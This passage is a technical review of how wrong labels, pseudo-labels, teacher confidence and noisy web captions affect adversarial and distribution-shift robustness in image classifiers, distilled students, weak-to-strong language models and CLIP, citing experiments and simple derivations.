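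The effect of wrong labels also depends on where they enter the min-max problem. They improve robustness when training uses them to update the weights, but reduce it when only the attack uses them. An attack that maximizes the loss on a wrong label often makes the image look more like its true class, so the network trains on fewer images that could mislead it.

In the table, NoiLIn's robust accuracy at the end of training is slightly below that of standard adversarial training stopped at its best point. On this network, NoiLIn mainly removes the need to stop at the right moment. The gains were somewhat larger on a bigger network, where the best robust accuracy rose from 51.06% to 52.50%. When Zhang and colleagues added NoiLIn to a stronger method that already had little robust overfitting, robust accuracy barely changed (55.88% to 56.12%), but clean accuracy rose from 84.48% to 86.69%.

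NoiLIn also helped when some training labels were already wrong. Zhang and colleagues put fixed random errors on 5% to 50% of CIFAR-10's labels, and NoiLIn did better than standard adversarial training at every noise rate. Both methods trained on the same noisy data, so the result doesn't show that the original errors were useful. NoiLIn needs a validation set with clean labels to decide how much noise to inject, so anyone using it on noisy data would first need to check the labels on a small sample.

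## Can labels produced by another model teach robustness?

Labels from another model can help train a robust classifier, even if many of them are wrong, as long as training includes adversarially altered images. A model that only learns to match a robust teacher's answers on ordinary inputs gains less robustness, and a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. The robustness tests described here used image classifiers and text models, so their results apply only indirectly to vision-language models.

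### Pseudo-labels in adversarial training

In 2019, two groups working independently used pseudo-labels to give adversarial training more images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, start from the fact that a model can fail in two ways. It can misclassify the original image, or it can change its answer when someone attacks the image. Its error under attack is therefore at most

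$$P(\text{wrong on the clean image})+P(\text{the attack changes the answer})$$

Only the first term depends on the correct label. Comparing the model's answers before and after the attack is enough to estimate the second. The second term is also larger. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87% of clean photos correctly but only 46% under attack at 8/255. Ordinary mistakes account for 13 points of its error and changed answers for another 41.

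The other group, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. That classifier then assigns a pseudo-label ỹ to each unlabelled image, and a new model trains on both sets with the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

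The loss comes from TRADES, an existing form of adversarial training. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight given to stability under attack. A wrong pseudo-label affects only the first term of the loss. Uesato and colleagues combined two related methods. One uses fixed pseudo-labels, and the other uses the model's current prediction for the clean image as the target for the attacked image.

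To measure how much missing labels reduce robustness, they hid most of the labels in two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The training data included 32,000 unlabelled photos from CIFAR-10 and 60,000 from SVHN. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 2.5/255 for SVHN.

| Dataset | True labels kept | Labelled photos only | With the unlabelled photos | With all true labels |
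|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The paper reports that its method achieves over 95% of the improvement that true labels would bring, but the accuracies in its table give about 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Similarly, when Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 photos to the SVHN training set, pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and replacing them with the true labels added at most one more. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on more images.

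Both groups then turned to photos from the web. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its makers gathered by searching the web for about 75,000 words. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 of these photos and added them to CIFAR-10. These are their results at 8/255, under the strongest of the attacks they tried:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
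|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training on the same photos | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked photos. The model in the last row trained on the same extra photos without attacks. It became very accurate on clean photos but had no robustness, so the photos and their pseudo-labels provide robustness only when the model also trains on attacked images.

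Uesato and colleagues gained less from the same source. With the network design that TRADES used, adding 200,000 web photos raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 53.35% under their strongest attack, although the gain appeared to be five points under the weaker 20-step attack. They reached their best result, 56.30%, only with a network about three times as deep. With 500,000 photos, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, which they attribute to photos that don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues used the same number and still gained, so how researchers select photos may matter more than how many they add.

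### Why robustness needs more examples

Both groups also prove that pseudo-labels work in an artificial example that Schmidt and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two classes, y = 1 (say, beagles) and y = −1 (basset hounds). Each image is x = yμ plus random noise of variance σ² in every value, where μ is the pattern that distinguishes the classes. The learner multiplies each training image by its label and takes the average:

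$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i=\mu+\text{noise of variance }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The model then classifies a new image by the sign of w · x. As with any linear score, an attacker with budget ε can lower the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The model's robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

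where Φ is the normal distribution function and ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Setting ε to zero gives clean accuracy.

Suppose an image has a million values, every entry of μ is 1, and the noise has variance 1,000. The noise in a single value is then about 32 times as large as the signal. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
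| 1 | 84% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Ten examples are enough for almost perfect clean accuracy because the errors in the million weights mostly cancel on an ordinary image. An attacker can make them all count in the same direction, so a robust model needs each weight to be more accurate. If n₀ examples give a useful clean accuracy, Carmon and colleagues show that robust accuracy takes roughly

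$$n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples, where d is the number of values in an image. In the example, n₀ = 1 gives about 40. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, so the extra need isn't a weakness of simple averaging.

### Random and systematic label errors

Now suppose that each label is correct with a probability of 80%, independently of everything else. A correct label contributes μ to the average and a wrong one contributes −μ, so the signal shrinks to (0.8 − 0.2)μ = 0.6μ. The noise stays the same size. Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change any answer, so dividing it by 0.6 gives an equivalent classifier:

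$$\frac{w}{0.6}=\mu+\text{noise of variance }\frac{\sigma^2}{(0.6)^2\,n}$$

The learner therefore needs 1/(0.6)², or about 2.8, times as many examples. In the table's last row, 278 examples with these labels would be as useful as 100 correctly labelled ones. For a label accuracy of q, the factor is 1/(2q − 1)², which is about 1.6 at 90% and 25 at 60%. At 50%, no amount of data helps.

In this example, a classifier trained on one labelled image is right 84% of the time. At that accuracy, one true label and about 215 pseudo-labels would be as useful as 100 true labels. The classifier's mistakes depend partly on the noise in each image, so they are not strictly independent, but the dependence involves a single direction among a million and has almost no effect. Carmon and colleagues prove a more conservative guarantee, which allows for pseudo-labels that are right only about 58% of the time.

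The same calculation applies to irrelevant images, which add noise but no signal. If only half the unlabelled images contain either breed, the signal halves, and the learner needs four times as many images in total.

Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose half the photos of each breed show grass. Grass adds a pattern c to the image, as strong as μ in every value but unrelated to it, and the other photos have −c instead. The labelling model leans towards "beagle" when there is grass. It labels every beagle on grass and every basset hound elsewhere correctly, but gets 40% of the remaining photos wrong. Its overall accuracy is again 80%. With unlimited data, the average becomes

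$$w=0.6\,\mu+0.4\,c$$

For a beagle photographed indoors, the grass pattern counts against the correct answer, and the score per value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The weights have an average size of 0.6, so the attacker can lower the score by 0.6ε per value and succeeds once ε exceeds one third. With random errors, c would average out, the score per value would be 0.6, and the attack would fail until ε reached 1. Systematic errors therefore let an attack on half the photos succeed with a third of the perturbation. Clean accuracy is almost perfect in both cases, so a test on clean images would not reveal the problem, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

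The errors in real pseudo-labels are partly systematic, so Uesato and colleagues compared them with random errors on CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers on 500 to 20,000 photos, which gave label error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each classifier then labelled 16,000 other photos for adversarial training, alongside 4,000 photos with true labels. In a second series of experiments, the researchers replaced correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones.

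With random errors, robust accuracy barely changed until about 20% of the labels were wrong. At about 50%, it had fallen by less than 10 points and was still 8.0 points above the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled photos. With a classifier's own errors, robust accuracy stayed almost flat up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% the gain over that method was 6.3 points. The 8.0-point gain came from the test with random errors, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to a base classifier with nearly 50% error. The gain was smaller with a real classifier's errors, as we would expect from the grass example, but the difference is under two points.

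Under the two-class formula, there would be no useful gain at error rates near 50%. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, however, the correct label is still by far the most common when half the labels are wrong at random. The stability part of the error also matters more than the classification part. When Uesato and colleagues used the pseudo-labels for ordinary training instead, clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for every extra point of classifier error, much more steeply than robust accuracy did.

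### Strong teachers and weak students

Researchers have since extended these methods to images made by generative models. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues published a robust network trained on 100 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen substantially. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) lists a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71% under AutoAttack. Network designs changed over the same period, so the increase doesn't show the effect of generated images alone.

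Such networks are large, and it would be useful to transfer their robustness to smaller ones. In adversarial distillation, a small student trains on attacked images to match the probabilities that a robust teacher gives to each class. With p_T for the teacher's probabilities and p_θ for the student's, the loss for one image is

$$-\sum_k p_T(k\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)$$

where δ is an attack on the student. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single label. They might say that a photo is 80% likely to show a beagle and 15% likely to show a basset hound.

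Lee and Chung tested whether the most robust teacher produces the most robust student, using CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 students and an existing distillation method called RSLAD. The last column shows how far the student's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from its peak by the end of training.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's fall from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
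| Chen and Lee, 2021 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The difference in size between teacher and student, which researchers had blamed for similar results, doesn't explain the results in the table. The Rebuffi network is larger than the Gowal network and about equally robust, yet its student scored almost 10 points higher.

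Lee and Chung found that the bad teachers were much more confident than the good ones about images altered to mislead the student. The good teachers could still classify these images correctly, but they gave some probability to other classes. To test the effect of confidence separately, the researchers kept the Rebuffi teacher and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its probabilities. As this raised the confidence of the targets, the students' predictions under attack varied more from one training set to another, and this variation was associated with robust overfitting. Because the added labels were correct, the problem in this experiment was too much confidence.

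### Why confident labels can cause memorisation

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation for the harm. Some photos are too hard for a small network to classify robustly, even when a larger network can. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods with ten random starts each. They call a photo "robustly unlearnable" for a design if all 60 networks failed on it, each at its most robust point in training. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

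A simple calculation shows what a confident label does to such a photo. With two classes, let p_S be the student's probability for the correct class and p_T the teacher's. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for that class is

$$p_S-p_T$$

Suppose the photo contains a robust clue that the teacher can use but the student cannot represent. The student has no usable clue, so p_S is 0.5. If the teacher is certain (p_T = 1), the slope is −0.5, and each update pushes the student to become more confident. The student can do this only by using features peculiar to that photo, such as random background noise. If the teacher is also uncertain (p_T = 0.5), the slope is zero and the photo has no effect.

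Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a small two-layer network. Whether the teacher is uncertain or confident, the student first learns the robust clue that it can represent. With an uncertain teacher, the student's robust error on new images containing that clue then approaches zero. With a confident teacher, the student memorises the noise in at least one training image, and an attacker can use the memorised pattern to make it fail on at least about half of new images, including some that it would otherwise classify robustly.

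The proof makes strong assumptions. The student cannot represent the second clue, and attacks during training change only the part of the image that contains the clue. Attacks at test time can also change the noise, so training never covers the kind of attack that later succeeds. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such idealised training points to the teacher's labels as the cause, but standard adversarial training attacks the whole image.

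Their experiments on real photos avoid this restriction. They replaced up to 20% of the learnable photos in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. Robust accuracy on test images fell with ordinary adversarial training and with the confident Gowal teacher, but stayed stable with the uncertain teacher from Chen and Lee. The uncertain teacher's student never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training photos, as expected if it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

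They then compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. Entropy measures a teacher's uncertainty and is zero when the teacher puts all the probability on one class.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable photos | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
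| Student's fall from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. The best method with the confident teacher produced a student with 43.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the worst method with the uncertain teacher produced one with 48.66%. The teachers may differ in more than confidence, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. Across a wider collection of public models, however, the teacher's entropy on unlearnable photos predicted the student's robustness well, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust students. Together with the 2025 experiment that changed only the certainty of the labels, this makes overconfidence a convincing explanation.

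The finding also gives developers a low-compute way to choose a teacher. They can train one model with ordinary adversarial training, collect the training photos it gets wrong at its most robust point, and pick the teacher that is least certain about those photos.

These results can be reconciled with the 2019 success of hard pseudo-labels, which assign all probability to one class. Robust self-training adds hundreds of thousands of new images, and the benefit of these images can outweigh the harm from overconfident labels. Adversarial distillation in these tests used the same images, so the labels were the main thing that changed.

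### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training the teacher is the less capable model. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong pre-trained language models usually outperform the weak models whose labels they learn from. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified model of why. Let v be the correct weights and w the student's. If pre-training has already brought w close enough to v, the loss L on the weak teacher's labels satisfies

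$$\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-v)\;\ge\;m\,\|w-v\|^2-\varphi\,\|w-v\|$$

where φ limits how far the teacher's systematic errors can distort the gradient and m is a positive constant. When the right-hand side is positive, a small training step along the average gradient moves the student towards v. That holds as long as its distance from v is more than φ/m. Closer than that, the teacher's systematic errors can cancel the improvement. The student can therefore surpass its teacher, but its progress stops at a level that the teacher's bias sets.

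Without pre-training, the student in this model fails to learn even from correct labels. The proof guarantees success only if pre-training brings the weights within a few degrees of the correct direction, although simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of models from the Pythia and OLMo language model families, saved at different points in pre-training. Weak-to-strong training failed with early versions and worked with later ones. The analysis concerns ordinary error, with no attacker, but the grass example suggests that a bias too small to affect clean accuracy could still matter under attack.

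Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether robustness passes from a weak teacher to a strong student. They used Pythia models on AdvGLUE++, a collection of six language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with ordinary and attacked versions of the texts. The main teacher had 14 million parameters and the main student 410 million. The teacher learned from true labels on 40% of the texts and labelled another 40% for the student, and the remaining 20% served as the test set. Robustness training, where they used it, mixed the losses on an ordinary text x and its attacked version x′:

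$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x'),y)$$

They chose λ = 0.3, so attacked texts made up 30% of the loss. They then compared three arrangements:

| Robustness training | Teacher's accuracy on attacked texts | Did the student surpass the teacher on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 71% | Yes |
| Teacher only | 78% | No |
| Both models | 78% | Yes |

When only the teacher had robustness training, the student became more robust than when neither model had it, so the labels passed on some of the benefit. But the student didn't surpass the teacher. A likely reason is that it learned from the teacher's answers to ordinary texts, and those answers contain little information about how the teacher responds when someone changes a few words. The CIFAR-10 model with 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robustness is a more extreme case of the same problem.

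When both models were trained on attacked texts, the student again outperformed the teacher, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. This also worked with a student of 6.9 billion parameters, but it failed when the teacher had 70 million parameters instead of 14 million, with students of either 410 million or 1 billion. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the strong model may already be able to learn robustness without the teacher, or that the relative size of the two models affects the transfer. Neither suggestion has been tested directly. A simpler possibility is that the 14-million-parameter model is so weak that almost any larger model can outperform it.

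Robustness to distribution shift passed from teacher to student more easily. The student outscored its teacher in all three arrangements on reviews rewritten in other styles, including Shakespearean English. When only the teacher was trained for this robustness, it scored 72% and the student scored 75%. The training added random rather than adversarial noise to the vectors that represent words.

### Robustness or general ability?

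The attacked texts in AdvGLUE++ are a fixed set, made by existing attack programs that add typing errors, swap in similar words and change phrases in other ways. They were not optimised to mislead the students in this study, so a model can do well on them and still fail when someone attacks it directly. The same is true of images made to mislead a different encoder.

The first row of the table suggests that the test partly measures general ability, because the larger model did better on the attacked texts even though neither model had any robustness training. A better language model is more likely to interpret a misspelt word or an unusual synonym correctly.

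Robustness training raised the teacher's score on attacked texts by seven points while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly, so a better general grasp of language can't fully explain the gain. However, the training and test texts came from the same five attack methods. The teacher may have learned to recognise the changes those methods typically make, in which case it might gain little against a method it hasn't seen.

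An adaptive test would attack each trained model separately, allow the same number of changes to each text, and count only the texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. If the student still lost fewer correct answers than its teacher, that would be better evidence that it was more robust.

### Weak-to-strong training of CLIP

Li and colleagues found that CLIP can also outperform a weaker image classifier that labels its training data. Their method, class prototype learning, leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged. It adjusts only the class vectors that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification until CLIP's probabilities come close to the weak classifier's.

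The table gives their accuracies on the six styles of DomainNet. The last column is for a strong model trained on the true labels.

| Style | Weak teacher | CLIP trained on its labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15% | 73.10% | 74.27% |
| Infographics | 31.71% | 46.14% | 50.84% |
| Paintings | 67.90% | 71.80% | 72.24% |
| Quick drawings | 46.70% | 47.96% | 49.92% |
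| Photographs | 85.10% | 85.41% | 85.34% |
| Sketches | 52.26% | 64.01% | 66.64% |

On average, the CLIP student scored 64.7% and its teacher 58.5%, and the student recovered about 78% of the gap between the teacher and a model trained on true labels. Simpler training methods did worse. For example, a linear classifier trained on the teacher's top choices averaged 57.7%, slightly below the teacher. On the clip-art task, the student's accuracy stayed close to 72% with five different teachers, whose accuracies ranged from 51% to 69%. The student starts from class vectors that CLIP already provides, so part of its lead probably comes from what CLIP had learned before training on the teacher's labels.

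All of these figures are clean accuracies, so they don't measure adversarial robustness. They don't measure robustness to distribution shift either, because Li and colleagues treated each style as a separate task. A model tested on sketches, for example, had also been trained on sketches.

The trained model would probably fail under attack. Like learned text prompts, the method changes only the class vectors, so the image encoder is as easy to attack as ordinary CLIP's. To make such a model robust, a developer would probably have to start from a robust encoder such as FARE, or use the weak classifier's labels to train the image encoder on attacked images.

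## Does ordinary training on web captions make a model robust?

Ordinary training on web captions makes CLIP-type models more robust to distribution shift but not to adversarial attacks. CLIP handles sketches and unusual camera angles much better than models trained on ImageNet, yet an attacker with its weights can mislead it on almost any photo by changing each pixel value by 2/255. Accidental caption errors lower accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. Studies of these errors don't include adversarial attacks, so the errors' effect on adversarial robustness is unknown. Deliberate errors are more dangerous, because a few false captions can let an attacker choose the model's answer for a particular photo.

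### What a web caption teaches

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. A photo that ImageNet labels "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck", and one of a rocking chair is titled "Silent Rocker". The class name appears in the title, description or tags of 94% of the photos, but in the title of only 52%. These figures are probably higher than for typical web photos, because ImageNet's makers found many of their photos by searching for class names. Only 11.4% of the photos in YFCC-15M, a general collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, have a title or description that matches exactly one ImageNet class.

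A caption can therefore be partial, wrong or about something else. Suppose a photo shows a beagle on a sofa, and the strongest competing caption in the batch, "Puppies in the garden", has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the photo. The table shows the effect of the image half of the contrastive loss for three possible captions, using made-up cosines and CLIP's scaling factor of 100. The pull is how strongly training raises the cosine between the photo and its caption, as a share of the maximum.

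| Caption paired with the photo | Problem | Cosine | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asleep on the sofa again" | Doesn't mention the dog | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| "Our basset hound, Daisy" | Names the wrong breed | 0.27 | 0.13 | 12% |
| "Sunday at grandma's" | Describes the occasion | 0.20 | 5.0 | 99% |

With the partial caption, the model can match the photo to its text using the sofa alone, so training does almost nothing to teach it to recognise the dog. A batch with several other sofa captions would require the model to use more detail, and one advantage of large batches is that they are more likely to include such captions. The wrong caption moves the model's representation of the photo slightly towards "basset hound". If such mistakes are rare and random, correct captions on other beagle photos outweigh them.

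The caption "Sunday at grandma's" influences the model most, although it doesn't describe what the photo shows. If many captions about grandmothers accompany pictures of old-fashioned living rooms, the model can lower its loss by learning that connection. Otherwise, it can lower its loss only by memorising this particular photo and caption.

Irrelevant text in captions lowers accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on the recovered titles, descriptions and tags, and it classified 31.5% of ImageNet's test photos correctly. When they replaced each caption with a simple sentence containing the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the 48.7% of an ordinary classifier trained on the same photos. But cleaning the data can also lower accuracy. Keeping only English captions removed about a fifth of the photos and reduced accuracy from 31.5% to 26.5%.

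### Where CLIP's distribution-shift robustness comes from

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so Fang and colleagues compare models using effective robustness. They first fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet, using models trained on ImageNet. A new model's effective robustness is

$$\rho=\text{accuracy on shifted images}-\beta(\text{accuracy on ImageNet})$$

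Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, while CLIP loses about 6. If one of these models and CLIP both score 75% on ImageNet, they score about 63% and 69% respectively on ImageNetV2. The difference of about 6 points is CLIP's effective robustness.

CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways, and the researchers tested each difference as a possible cause:

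| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies removed images at random | None, although accuracy fell |
| Captions instead of labels | CLIP and a classifier trained on the same ImageNet photos | About the same for both |
| Wording of the prompts | More than 100 combinations of prompts and class names | Gains only where accuracy fell |
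| Contrastive loss | Three image-only methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of training images | YFCC photos instead of ImageNet photos | Clear improvement |

Fang and colleagues also trained a model on YFCC-15M with almost no use of language. The model first learned from the photos alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same photo, and was then fine-tuned on the 1.7 million photos whose text matched exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, while a CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. They conclude that the variety of the training images produces the robustness. Captions contribute indirectly, by making it possible to collect varied images without labeling them by hand.

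The controlled experiments used models much less accurate than the original CLIP, so the result may not hold fully at larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

One alternative explanation is that web collections already contain images much like the test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, have near-duplicates in the web collection LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. Similar training images also help a model classify the test images. A CLIP model classified 35% of sketches correctly when they had no close match in its training data and up to 69% when they had a duplicate.

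To test how much this matters, the researchers removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image was, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell only slightly overall, so near-copies of the test images can't explain most of CLIP's advantage. Variety in the training data remains a plausible cause.

### Why variety does not stop an attacker

Fang and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial perturbations from their study. Accuracy on shifted images is an average over pictures that people happened to draw or photograph. Robust accuracy depends on the worst image an attacker can find within the budget, even if no camera would produce it.

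Suppose that only one in a trillion of the possible images within 4/255 of each training photo is misclassified. CLIP-type models often train for 32 passes, which for 400 million photos makes 12.8 billion views. Even if training added fresh random noise of up to 4/255 at every view, the chance that a misclassified image would appear even once would be about 1%. Training could not correct errors that never appeared in it, and ordinary tests would not reveal them, but an attacker can still find them quickly by following the gradient.

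Training on varied images makes a model rely less on clues that change with style, such as colour. However, an attacker may still be able to erase a clue shared by photos and sketches by making small changes to many pixels. The contrastive loss does not discourage the model from using such clues, because ordinary training computes it on the image itself (usually after random cropping) and never on the slightly altered version that would most increase the loss.

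In tests by Carmon and colleagues, ordinary self-training on web photos also produced high clean accuracy but no adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar images, as FARE's loss of accuracy on satellite photos showed.

### Wrong captions in pre-training

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately added errors to training data to measure how wrong labels affect a pre-trained model. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels changed at random, and CLIP-type models on YFCC-15M with the same shares of captions swapped between randomly chosen photos. An extended version, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), added a larger network, ViT-B/16, trained on about 27 million captioned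 images. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, measured zero-shot for the models trained on captions.

| Errors added | ResNet-50, class labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B/16, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96% | 32.64% | 45.43% |
| 5% | 79.18% | 30.86% | 44.10% |
| 10% | 78.61% | 29.54% | 43.22% |
| 20% | 76.27% | 27.72% | 40.48% |
| 30% | 73.11% | 26.53% | 38.57% |

The 0% row for captions has no added errors, but an unknown share of the original web captions were already bad.

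Next, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its image vectors for 14 other datasets. When the training and test images came from the same source, networks with 5% or 10% added errors did slightly better on average than those with none. When the test images came from a different source, such as sketches or clip art after training on photos, accuracy fell at 5% and kept falling as the errors increased. Fine-tuning some or all of the network's weights produced the same pattern with smaller differences.

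The benefit of slight noise can be tiny. In an object detector built on ResNet-50, 5% noise raised the detection score from 38.5 to 38.6. The harm to performance on shifted images matters more for anyone who trains on web data.

Chen and colleagues explain both effects by how the image vectors spread out. They collect the vectors for a dataset in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then calculate the entropy of the normalised values and the share of the largest:

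$$-\sum_i s_i\log s_i\quad\text{and}\quad s_1,\qquad\text{where } s_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If the singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 70% and the entropy is 0.94. If they are 4, 2, 2 and 2, the share falls to 40% and the entropy rises to 1.33. Label noise likewise lowered the largest share and raised the entropy in the networks. Using more directions can help a new classifier separate familiar images, at least until many of those directions encode errors. Networks with a weaker main direction were less accurate on shifted images. These are correlations across a small number of noise levels, so they don't prove that the spread of the vectors causes either effect.

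None of these tests measures robustness to an adversary. Despite its name, ImageNet-Adv contains natural photos that people selected because an earlier network misclassified them. Attacking the networks with the same perturbation budget wouldn't show whether training on captions helps, because undefended models usually score close to zero whatever labels they were trained on. It would be more useful to compare the smallest perturbation that misleads each network, or to adversarially fine-tune all of them in the same way and then attack them.

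A study of medical models is even easier to misread. Han, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise...*, trained CLIP-type models on radiology images after altering 5% to 30% of the image-caption pairs. In one version, they used PGD to alter images so that a public CLIP encoder would represent each one like an unrelated image. In the other, a language model changed up to five words of the caption, for example to name a different body part or reverse a finding.

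Han and colleagues report that moderate noise "enhances model robustness", but they measured accuracy on unaltered test images. Zero-shot accuracy on one set of chest X-rays rose from 72.4% to 72.9% when 5% of the training images were attacked, and fell to 69.9% when 30% were. A half-point gain could easily be due to chance. They altered the images once, against a different model, whereas adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model as it learns. Their procedure would probably provide little protection against direct attacks on the finished model.

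### Does CLIP fit its wrong captions?

The theorem on fitted label noise applies only to models that fit every label, and a CLIP-type model probably can't fit every caption. If two different photos in a batch both have the caption "Sunday at grandma's", the model must give both copies of the caption the same probability. Neither copy can get more than half, so the image loss for each photo is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Web collections also contain far more pairs than the datasets used to test the theorem, and training uses each pair only a few dozen times.

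Still, CLIP-type models memorise some pairs, including wrong ones. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measure this by comparing a model f, trained with a given pair, with a model g trained without it. For image I and text T, their score is

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A_f(I,T)-A_g(I,T)$$

where A is the cosine similarity of the pair minus the average similarities of the image with unrelated texts and of the text with unrelated images. A pair that is simply easy scores high in both models, so the difference stays small.

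They trained models on COCO, using wrong or imprecise captions for 500 of the 5,000 image-caption pairs whose memorisation they measured. Those 500 pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones. Removing the most memorised pairs from training improved the model's accuracy on new images, which suggests that training on them was mostly unhelpful. However, these models made 100 passes through a small dataset, so they had many more chances to memorise each pair than a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

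Even a memorised caption may not help an attacker. Training pulls a photo captioned "Sunday at grandma's" towards text that isn't one of the candidate classes, so moving another photo's embedding close to it won't necessarily produce any particular wrong answer. A caption that names the wrong object is more like a wrong label in CIFAR-10, which is always one of the ten classes the model can predict.

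Which encoder memorises false pairs also matters. The model can fit a false pair by moving the image's vector, the caption's vector or both. Wang and colleagues found that the text encoder contributes more to memorisation than the image encoder. If a caption error mainly changes that caption's vector, it may leave few weaknesses for image attacks to exploit.

The size of the dataset has the opposite effect. If 1% of 400 million captions name the wrong object and the model fits only 1% of those, it still fits 40,000 errors, while a CIFAR-10 model that fits 5% label noise fits 2,500. But CLIP's errors are spread over a much wider range of images, so it's unclear which model would have more errors within an attacker's reach. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether web captions make CLIP vulnerable.

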